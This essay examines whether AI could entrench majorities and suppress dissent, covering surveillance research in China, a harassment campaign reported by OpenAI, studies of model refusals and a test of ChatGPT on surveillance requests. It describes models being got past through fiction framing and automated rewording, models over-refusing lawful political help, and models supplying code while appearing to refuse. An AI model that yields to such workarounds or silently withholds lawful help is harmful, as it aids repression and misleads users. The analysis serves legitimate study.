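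The nearest tests with chatbots did not measure whether people would still speak up among other people. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, found that groups of language models moved towards a dominant majority when each model had a persona and could see earlier opinions. Models have no social ties to lose, so the result shows that their output can follow this pattern without the fear of isolation that supposedly drives it in people. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) put people in a chat with three AI agents. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. That is close to the situation Noelle-Neumann described, but the researchers recorded participants' opinions and confidence rather than their willingness to speak up.

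AI can also speak on a minority's behalf, with mixed results. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. When an AI system posted its own objections to the emerging consensus, the atmosphere improved. When it reworded the junior members' private messages and mixed them with its own arguments, participation rose, but the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted messages from a machine, so the juniors felt ignored even when the group had heard their views. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that the bot had this effect even when people knew it was AI. Whether an assistant silences people or encourages them to speak probably depends on what its designers want it to do.

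### How a committed minority can win

If assistants do shrink a dissenting group, how small would it have to become before it no longer mattered? Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a minority must be to overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name.

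The researchers then added people who always used a different name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it was between 25% and 31%, at least 72% were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and in one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

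People in the experiment choose the name that has worked best in their recent encounters. Someone who happens to meet several committed members in a row switches to the new name, which makes others slightly more likely to encounter it. If the committed group is smaller than the threshold, these converts soon meet enough users of the old name to switch back. Above that size, people adopt the new name faster than converts abandon it.

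The 25% threshold can vary, and Centola and colleagues do not present it as a law of politics. Their theoretical model gives a different threshold when people remember more of their past encounters. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the typical range at 20% to 30%. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* cites estimates from 10% to 40%, and as low as 0.3% for some changes in language.

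The experiment also leaves out most of what makes politics difficult. Participants had little reason to care whether a stranger's face was called Emma or Sophie, and they earned more by matching their partners. Opponents of same-sex marriage had convictions and gained little by agreeing with supporters. American support for same-sex marriage was already above the experiment's threshold in 1996, but no state's voters approved it until 2012. Many of those supporters were probably not committed in Centola's sense, since they would have told a pollster their view but not argued for it with their families.

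The experiment also did not include an assistant, so an assistant's effect on the threshold has to be inferred. Suppose a tenth of the encounters a person remembers are with an assistant that always uses the established name. A minority of 25% would then account for only 22.5% of those encounters. To be as visible as before, it would have to grow to almost 28% (0.25 divided by 0.9), or to 33% if a quarter of encounters were with the assistant. These are minimum figures, because the assistant would also dilute the influence of later converts. If half of all encounters were with the assistant, the new name would make up at most half of the uses anyone saw, even if everyone had adopted it.

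So a small pull would make change harder, and a very large one could prevent it. Two findings suggest that a minority can still overturn a majority when the pull is moderate. Centola and colleagues extended their theoretical model to people with a bias towards the established convention, and found that the minority had to be only slightly larger. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports a similar game among language models, which favoured some names over others, and a favoured name took a larger minority to overturn. But in one population the bias against the weaker name was so strong that the models abandoned it without any committed minority. If developers kept retraining the assistant to match current opinion, its pull would also stop protecting the old majority and start to help the new view once more than half of people held it.

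In these experiments, the researchers supplied the committed minority and told its members never to give in. The results therefore show what a determined group can achieve once it exists, but not whether people who grow up with majority-leaning assistants would form one.

### Short experiments and permanent majorities

Influence can matter without being permanent. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of writing experiments, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. That would be a serious harm, but the losers could campaign again four years later.

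None of these experiments can show whether influence alone would make a majority permanent. Those on political opinion followed people for little more than a month, and the participants' friends, colleagues and newspapers were not using the same assistant. The experiments may therefore underestimate the danger, because if everyone used the same assistant, its influence would also reach people through one another. However, researchers asked participants to discuss a political issue with a chatbot, whereas in ordinary life people can ignore politics, so the effect may also be smaller outside the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion, since it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, demanding political conversation with a machine.

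A better test would give whole schools or towns assistants with different leans for several years. Researchers would record the spread of opinion, what people were willing to say in public, and how many new campaigns and associations formed. They would then swap the assistants to see whether opinion moved again. Such a trial would be expensive and hard to justify ethically, but smaller versions are possible. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised studies on their own users, or that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

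## What AI has done to dissent so far

Governments have used enforcement systems on whole populations for about 20 years, so researchers can compare places that got them early with places that got them late. The best data come from China and mostly concern systems older and simpler than today's language models.

### Identifying, sorting, deciding and acting

To suppress a dissenter, a government has to identify the person, sort them from everyone else, decide what to do, and act. Software now handles much of the identifying and sorting. People still make most of the decisions and carry out the arrests.

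China's Golden Shield, a national police network that the central government approved in 2001, divides the work of stopping dissent between software and police officers. According to *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020), when a petitioner on a police blacklist books a train to Beijing to complain to higher authorities, the system automatically alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

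Facial recognition has since made it easier to identify people who show no ID. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries. One of them, Sfera, lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces. By 2022, police had used Sfera to identify 141 Moscow residents and detain them for protesting. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when nobody had yet planned a protest.

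In Xinjiang, in western China, a police platform combines medical records, electricity use, phone data and camera footage on the Uyghur minority. Some of the cameras run software that tries to recognise Uyghur faces. Investigators found that the police chose whom to detain using simple rules, not machine-learned predictions. The police used advanced technology for surveillance, but needed only a crude selection method to carry out mass detention.

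Human review can also mean very little. Sania and colleagues cite reports that Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a military system called Lavender had picked as a target, checking only whether the target was male. Lavender is a weapon of war, not a tool against dissent, but a police officer with a long list and a quota could review names just as hastily. In the United States, police who search a private network of licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities must give a reason, but many give one too vague to audit.

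Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left features that restrain it to later work, so their comparison cannot show how often safeguards succeed. Safeguards did sometimes succeed. Amsterdam, for example, scrapped a system for detecting welfare fraud after audits found it biased.

### Political prisoners and the Golden Shield

In Xu's theory, a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from grumblers has to keep everyone fairly content with schools and welfare, so that the grumblers do not join the opponents. Once surveillance reveals who the opponents are, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone content. The theory therefore predicts more repression and less spending on public services, and Xu found both in Chinese counties.

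Counties got the Golden Shield at different times, so Xu could compare how much early and late adopters changed over the same years. The first phase was mostly population databases and ID checks at places such as hotels, stations and internet cafés. After 2005, public security spending rose 4% to 12% more, depending on the statistical method, in counties that had finished this phase than in the others.

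The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in three waves that ended in 2012. Pilot counties then arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties did. Since the average was only 0.13, political arrests almost doubled. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

In absolute terms, this is one more prisoner per county every ten years, or about 66 a year across all the pilot counties. The records are incomplete, so the true number is probably higher. But even a few arrests can matter if the police choose the right people. Of the 4,531 detentions in the data, 82% were for political offences such as speech, association and spreading information, the activities that turn private opinion into a movement.

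By 2017 the difference between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests the police may have arrested most dissidents, or people may have learned to hide, but says the data cannot show which is right. The other counties may also have caught up, because the pilots were meant to demonstrate the cameras to them. If the police had run out of dissidents to arrest, the system had worked, but dissidents who had learned to hide could reappear, so the majority might not be permanent.

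### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied a newer technology, facial recognition. They collected news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands and threats. They matched these with government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

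A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest in a prefecture (the level of government above a county) led its security agencies to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition technology in the next quarter.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because the places with the most unrest buy the most facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using the weather, which the police can't control. Some weather makes people more likely to protest, particularly on days when others are protesting elsewhere in the country. The researchers estimated how much unrest the weather would normally produce, then checked whether it produced less where the police already had more facial recognition.

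An increase of one standard deviation in past police purchases of facial recognition software cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter. If such weather would otherwise have led to eight additional incidents, it would have led to six. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. Cameras did not reduce it without the software, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better government in places with more AI.

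The estimate is fairly imprecise, and in its basic form it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. It also covers only unrest triggered by weather, so we can't conclude that facial recognition reduced all protest by a quarter. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

The study also found a self-reinforcing effect, because suppressing protest helped to pay for better technology. Companies that won security contracts after local unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and were more likely to start exporting.

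Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers the following year, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is some evidence that AI can reduce a government's dependence on people, though these departments still needed officers on the street.

### Monitoring the people who do the watching

Newer research suggests that AI can also make those people more obedient. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes work by the sociologist Han Zhang, who analysed 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts. Chinese cities employ "grid workers", who each monitor a set of households, settle disputes and report trouble. The job is tedious and sometimes risky, and governments used to have little idea whether the workers were doing it. Many now carry phones that track their movements, and they have to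 upload live photos to show that they are on patrol.

Protests became less frequent in cities that monitored their grid workers this way. Zhang argues that monitoring the workers and monitoring the public each reduce protest on their own. Monitoring workers is also cheaper than monitoring the public and provokes less public opposition.

This fits what the political scientist Minxin Pei told Cheung (2024), that China's system of control depends less on facial recognition than on human organisation. It also gives some reason to doubt that a regime's own staff will refuse to cooperate. A grid worker with a tracked phone cannot easily skip a visit to a dissident, although the worker can still quietly warn the dissident during the visit.

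### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that the company banned a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had been asking ChatGPT to polish progress reports on "cyber special operations", their term for covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad.

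According to one report, 300 operators worked in the user's province, and similar teams elsewhere appear in other reports. OpenAI estimates the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user listed more than 100 tactics and claimed the teams were active on over 300 foreign platforms as well as Chinese ones.

A campaign against Hui Bo, a critic who posts on X, shows how such a team can use a platform's enforcement system against a dissenter. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to Hui, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused any penalty, but in late November 2025 X was restricting Hui's account, and lookalikes appeared above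 it in searches. In other cases, the user described supporting false complaints with AI-generated screenshots. Operators also forged documents from an American county court to get an account removed, but did not complete the attempt.

Other tactics were meant to frighten or isolate people. Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone pictures for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. They posed as US immigration officials to warn a critic in America that their public statements had broken the law. The user described officers inside China making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In one case, police arrested and interrogated a young woman they suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet.

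The user's reports described AI models, mostly Chinese ones that ran on the teams' own computers, as tools for monitoring, profiling, translating and writing. The teams said they had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which anyone can download. People chose the targets, ran the campaigns and made the arrests.

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister and had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan was to include fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right links. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found the campaign's hashtag and memes on several platforms, with accounts created around late October. None of this material appeared to come from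 OpenAI's models.

After the refusal, the operation could not use that model for planning, but it still had hundreds of staff and other models. A company's rules for its own model cannot stop people who can use another model or do the work themselves.

The campaign against Takaichi seems to have failed. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit view counts, and the most popular meme on one art site had 108 views. The user admitted that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Another report counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments.

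The harassment may have been more effective. The user reported that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. Staff who write progress reports have a reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI could verify only some of the claims. The accounts of Hui and Li Ying, a better-known target who posts as "Teacher Li", were still active at the end of November 2025.

### Why a detector can fail the police and still frighten people

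The operators in that case already knew whom they wanted to silence. Finding organisers the police do not know about is harder. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 10,000 of whom organise opposition, and the government has a detector that catches 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
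| Everyone else | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 109,800 | 9,890,200 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9% of the people on the list are organisers, because the detector's 1% error rate applies to non-organisers, who outnumber organisers 999 to 1. If 1,000 investigators spent two days on each suspect, they would need about 220 working days to get through the list, and would spend about 200 of them on harmless people. Further checks that make different mistakes would shorten the list, but until the police have them, the detector is a poor guide to whom to arrest.

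The detector could still deter people. It flags almost every organiser but only one in a hundred others, so anyone who wants to avoid trouble has a good reason to stay quiet. Questioning people flagged by mistake would also spread the warning. If the police question all 99,900 harmless suspects and each tells ten friends or relatives, with no overlap, about a million people will hear of it from someone close to them.

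This works only while mistakes are fairly rare. If the detector flagged half the population, staying quiet would offer little protection, and more people might join the opposition. A government willing to lock up large numbers of harmless people can tolerate many more mistakes, as the detentions in Xinjiang show.

### Measuring chilling effects

Researchers have measured this kind of deterrence less often than they have counted arrests. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both digital surveillance and surveillance by human agents made students less willing to take part in civic activities. But digital surveillance was less likely to damage the regime's legitimacy or students' trust in other people, which Xu attributes to the absence of a human agent intruding on their private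 lives.

Xu also tested whether the findings held outside the two universities, using a nationally representative survey and a natural experiment based on a deadly 2015 explosion in Tianjin (Rutgers University, *China Calendar*, 2022). Xu concludes that digital surveillance suppresses political participation and can expand quickly with little resistance.

If this is right, cameras remove an old disadvantage of secret police, whose informants deter the regime's opponents but also make enemies for it. However, the experiment recorded what students said they would do, and people who fear surveillance may also be careful about what they tell a researcher. The experiment also cannot show whether fear lasts. People might get used to the cameras, or pass the habit of silence on to their children.

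### Facial recognition at protests

The same technology is now used well beyond China. The British charity Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published on October 12, 2026, covers facial recognition, spyware, monitoring social media, intercepting communications and extracting data from phones. The charity finds that both democracies and autocracies use these tools against groups such as journalists and activists, and that this has a chilling effect. The report is a collection of cases, so it is better evidence that these practices exist than of how many people they have silenced.

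According to EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe* (2026), some governments scan protesters' faces openly and others do so secretly. Some have also banned face coverings at protests to make scanning easier. The report includes case studies from Britain, Brazil, Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, also reports the use of facial recognition at protests in Hungary and the Netherlands.

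In 2026, during mass youth protests in India over leaked exam papers, police sent vans with 360-degree cameras to scan the crowds and compare faces with police databases. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) reports that activists have brought two court cases, one before the Supreme Court. They want the judges to declare the surveillance unconstitutional and order the police to destroy the data.

Scanning a crowd does not disperse it, and nobody has shown that the vans kept Indian students from protesting. Protesters may face a greater danger later, in court. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* (2025) found that prosecutors in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas use material from protest surveillance as evidence. This evidence is often misleading, and the authorities may have deleted parts that would help the defence. A defendant who does not know how the police collected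 the footage cannot easily challenge it.

### Visas and speech in the United States

The clearest test of whether a democracy's courts can restrain such systems is under way in the United States. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists the government's main steps. In March 2025 the State Department launched "Catch and Revoke", an initiative to cancel the visas of students it accused of "pro-Hamas" activity. Later that month it told consular officers to review the social media of all student-visa applicants. In April the data company Palantir received $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a surveillance platform for the immigration enforcement agency, ICE.

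Three labour unions are suing over what they describe as AI-assisted surveillance of opinion. Their amended complaint of May 2026, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search noncitizens' posts for views it dislikes, then uses the threat of immigration enforcement to suppress those views. Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (2026) shows that the unions were still arguing in the spring that they had the right to sue.

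Judges have gone further in cases about the punishments themselves. In July 2026, Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked a policy that exposed foreign researchers to visa investigations and possible deportation for working on disinformation or content moderation (Ars Technica, *Judge*, 2026). At the end of August, Judge Noël Wise ruled more broadly that the government may not deport foreign students for what they say (Spitalniak, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, 2026).

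That case produced some of the most concrete evidence of a chilling effect, because it shows what people did rather than how they answered a survey. Buchanan (2026), in *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules*, reports that noncitizens at Stanford's student newspaper, all in the country lawfully, had quit, refused assignments, withheld articles or asked editors to take old ones down because they feared deportation. But it is impossible to say how much less afraid they would have been if officials had read their articles without AI.

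The law is not settled. Inside Higher Ed reported that in 2025 a judge threw out a challenge to the social media checks on student-visa applicants. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Government's Response and Reply* (2026) shows that on October 29 the government was still defending itself in a federal appeals court in a separate case over what its opponents call ideological deportation.

So far, the successful challenges have restricted what officials may do to people more than what information they may collect. If this continues, a later government could inherit the data and the software, and it would need only a more permissive court to use them.

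### Whom the systems served and how long suppression lasted

Most of this evidence concerns ruling groups. China's Communist Party does not face competitive elections, so it is unclear whether its opponents are a minority. Xu's results suggest that the party's interests and the public's can diverge, because surveillance was followed by cuts in services everyone used. Xinjiang looks more like a majority suppressing a minority, since Uyghurs are a small share of China's population, but no voters chose the policy.

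The American case is closer to what people fear from an elected majority, because voters chose the government. The government's direct targets cannot vote, though they can write and persuade people who do. It is also doubtful that the government was defending majority opinion, since many American voters criticise Israel too. In India, the students were complaining about unfair exams, which is not a fringe concern. An elected majority could use the same tools against a real minority, but these cases do not clearly show that happening.

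There is even less evidence on how long AI's effects on dissent last. Xu found that the cameras' effect on arrests lasted at least four years, and Beraja and colleagues' data end in 2020. The Communist Party had already ruled for more than half a century when it approved the Golden Shield, so we can learn little about the technology from the party's survival.

Surveillance has not prevented all large protests either. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns despite the cameras, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, which was much of what the protesters wanted. The police later traced and detained some of them.

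## Can an ordinary assistant become an instrument of suppression?

Police forces and security agencies bought or built most of today's enforcement systems for that purpose. A chat assistant can move some way towards the same role without new equipment if its developer complies with a government demand to make it refuse political requests. It still only answers questions, but it refuses to help people because of what they want to say or organise, so it is close to the line between an assistant and an enforcement system.

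### Assistants that refuse political requests

Chinese regulations require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' refusals follow the priorities of China's human censors. Earlier research found that those censors often tolerate criticism of the government, which leaders can use to spot problems, but remove posts that could help people act together.

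The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, covering 18 topics with 12 versions of each. The versions varied by whether the user wanted to organise other people or just express an opinion, whether the user supported or opposed the government, and whether the user was in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed from place to place. The researchers sent the requests to four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open-weight ones.

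| Type of lawful request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

The Chinese models refused the same request much more often when it was about China, which general caution cannot explain. They also refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, but only 42% of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. Simply defending the government's popularity would not produce this pattern, and neither would a majority-leaning default. The refusals also affect the organising stage, where an assistant that merely leans towards the majority does little harm.

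Refusing 42% of requests for simple criticism is still a lot, and more than the human censors' priorities would suggest. Three of the four Chinese models could tell criticism from organising, since they correctly labelled criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time when the researchers asked them only to classify the requests. One possible reason they still refused so much of it is that a developer risks more by allowing a forbidden answer than by refusing a harmless one.

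Counting refusals can also miss censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap in refusals between requests about China and those about other countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. But in 23% of the Chinese answers, compared with 2% of the English ones, the models avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels.

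The study does not show that regulation caused any of this, since the models' training data could have had the same effect. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China. In a separate comparison using harmful requests, the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that Chinese models as a group are especially strict about politics. There is much stronger evidence that individual models treat requests about China differently.

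### When withholding an answer counts as suppression

Every assistant refuses some requests, and few people object when it won't explain how to make a bomb. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, propose two tests for misuse. Withholding or distorting information is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. They accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins.

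The second test could cover a company whose assistant never recommends a competitor's products, which is unfair but has little to do with dissent. A narrower test works better here. An assistant suppresses dissent when people in power try to protect their position by making it withhold political help that its users cannot easily get elsewhere.

If one company's assistant declines to write campaign leaflets, the refusal is a nuisance, because the campaigner can use another assistant. If a government gives every licensed assistant the same orders and blocks the foreign ones, the campaigner gets the same refusal everywhere, which is suppression even though nobody has been punished. If the assistant also reports the campaigner to the police, it is monitoring people as well as refusing them, and has become a full enforcement system.

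An assistant could suppress dissent without making help impossible to get. Research on the Chinese internet, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that censorship can work by making information harder to reach, because most people give up even if a determined few persist. A distorted answer may work even better than a refusal because it provokes less curiosity.

These restrictions can spread beyond the country that imposed them. If a developer trains a refusal into a model's weights, every copy has it. The two small open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, refused 37% of requests set in China and 22% of the same requests set elsewhere. An open model therefore frees its users from a company's control over the service, but it may still refuse what the company trained it to refuse.

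### The censor's toolkit argument

Ball and Hackemann also argue more generally that alignment methods serve whoever chooses the model's goals. The same training can stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb or from discussing the 1989 massacre in Tiananmen Square. They describe how a censor could use each stage of a model's development.

Before training, developers filter the text a model learns from, and a censor can remove an event from this text so that the model never learns about it. This is expensive and requires control of the whole training process, but it is the hardest change to undo. Chinese companies reportedly filter their data with lists of forbidden keywords, and the Communist Party's newspaper has built a collection of approved text for training. Even some Western models avoid sensitive topics when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because so much of the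 available Chinese text has already been censored.

In preference training, the next stage, a censor can choose the raters, tell them what to prefer, or rewrite the written principles that some developers use instead of raters. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the party. Changes at this stage need less computing power, but later training or cleverly worded prompts can sometimes reverse them.

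The easiest controls to apply work while the model is running. A developer can change the hidden instructions that come before each conversation, or add a filter that blocks finished answers. Journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Private owners can use these controls too. Changes to the instructions for Grok, Elon Musk's assistant, apparently moved its answers towards Musk's views, and some of the changes led it to praise Hitler.

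Supporters of alignment can reply that the same methods make models refuse to help with repression. Liu and colleagues have preliminary evidence for this from 144 requests for help with authoritarian projects. Claude and Gemini refused relatively often and kept refusing when an automated search reworded the requests. The Chinese models also refused many requests at first, but after rewording they answered 74.5% of those they had refused in English. ChatGPT also refused to plan the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

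Giving up alignment would help police more than dissidents. A model that refused nobody would help an activist write a petition and help the police investigate everyone who signed it, and the police already have the records and the power to make arrests. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, partly because models without safeguards can do serious harm. They call for independent audits, better tests for suppressed topics and competition between developers.

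Their critics can also point out that governments have cruder tools, such as banning a model, and that courts in liberal democracies limit what a government can order. Refusals, however, restrain a government only while it depends on a model that someone else controls. A government that controls its own developers could have a model that refuses to help the activist but helps the police.

### What ChatGPT did when asked about surveillance

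Models built for the public do not reliably refuse repressive work either. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) describes a test of 110 prompts on ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. Half of the prompts asked for help in plain language, and the other half used known tricks to get around the model's safeguards, such as presenting the request as fiction.

ChatGPT gave substantive help in 73 cases (66%). It did so for 60% of the plain requests and 73% of the disguised ones, a smaller difference than one might expect.

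| Kind of help requested | Prompts | Substantive help given |
|---|---|---|
| Planning surveillance infrastructure | 15 | 80% |
| Profiling or locating individuals | 17 | 71% |
| Inferring private characteristics | 16 | 69% |
| Writing surveillance software | 17 | 65% |
| Automating surveillance with little human review | 15 | 53% |
| Disinformation and censorship | 18 | 44% |
| Combining several of these | 12 | 92% |

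ChatGPT was most helpful with requests that combined several capabilities, but that category had only 12 prompts, so one different answer would change the rate by about eight percentage points. Hussain suggests that surveillance requests often sound like ordinary engineering problems, so safeguards trained on openly harmful language may miss them. In a few cases, ChatGPT's response included a refusal but still supplied code for a narrower version of the request.

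The 66% covers only ChatGPT's answers to Hussain's prompts, so it doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain developed the prompts partly by trial and error on ChatGPT itself, ran most of them only once and could not find out which version of the model was answering. One person labeled the answers, though labels from two other AI models matched that person's between 85% and 96% of the time. Some requests also had legitimate uses. For example, a city might plan a camera network to manage traffic.

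The study did not compare ChatGPT's answers with what a web search would have found. Hussain thinks a skilled surveillance engineer would probably manage without ChatGPT's answers, and that they would mainly help less skilled people and governments with little technical capacity. So the results are more relevant to a small police force without programmers than to China, which already has the engineers.

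### What changes when a model does police work

Even a detailed answer about surveillance has no effect until somebody uses it. A police force can extend what the same model can do, starting with its access to records. If someone asks a chatbot who organised last Saturday's march, it will refuse or guess, because it lacks that information. If the police connect it to camera footage, phone records and case files, it may be able to name the organisers.

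The police would also give the model standing instructions to apply to every case, which makes its refusals a weaker safeguard. Liu and colleagues' automated search made up to 64 attempts at each refused request, and few ordinary users would try that many times. But a police department could spend an afternoon finding instructions that work and then use them on a million files. It could also divide the job so that each step looked routine, as in the earlier example of a tax agency whose AI auditors each see only one file.

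The department might also let the model's score decide who gets a permit, or ask an officer to approve hundreds of scores a day. A mistake or bias then affects someone who, unlike a chat user, cannot ignore the answer or switch to a competitor.

A majority-leaning default that might make a chat answer only slightly unfair could lead to unequal enforcement when police use the model to screen posts, even if no one orders it. Suppose a model checks harmless posts by 100,000 people who hold a popular opinion and 100,000 who oppose it. Because it treats the unpopular opinion as slightly more suspicious, it wrongly flags 1% of the supporters and 3% of the opponents. The police then investigate 1,000 supporters and 3,000 opponents for harmless posts.

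Government versions of a model may also have fewer safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude: its training, software that detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

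There are practical reasons for the difference. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. But because the versions differ, we can learn little about what a government's version would refuse by testing a public chatbot.

### What the companies' rules say

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all publish rules relevant to repression. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes furthest on illegitimate power. It notes that people who seized power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and it asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic requests it. Under the constitution, legitimacy depends on how people gain power, whether courts, elections and the press can hold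 them to account, and whether they act openly. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some specialised models do not fully fit it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, stated in late 2025 that nobody should use them for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI's usage policies at the time also prohibited specific practices, including real-time facial recognition in public places for law enforcement.

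In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services dealt more with how customers treat individuals than with who holds power. It prohibited persistent tracking of people without their valid consent. Microsoft also barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

A rule matters only if someone can detect a violation and act on it. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, but only after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could do this because it ran the servers. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon relies on similar control. According to Hussain, the agreement sets contractual limits, including one on mass domestic surveillance, and requires that the models run only in the cloud.

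Anthropic had much less control over the Pentagon's use of Claude. The district court found that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, that the company had no technical means of enforcing them, and that it could not directly see how the military used the model.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

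In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under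 two laws, so two courts heard the dispute.

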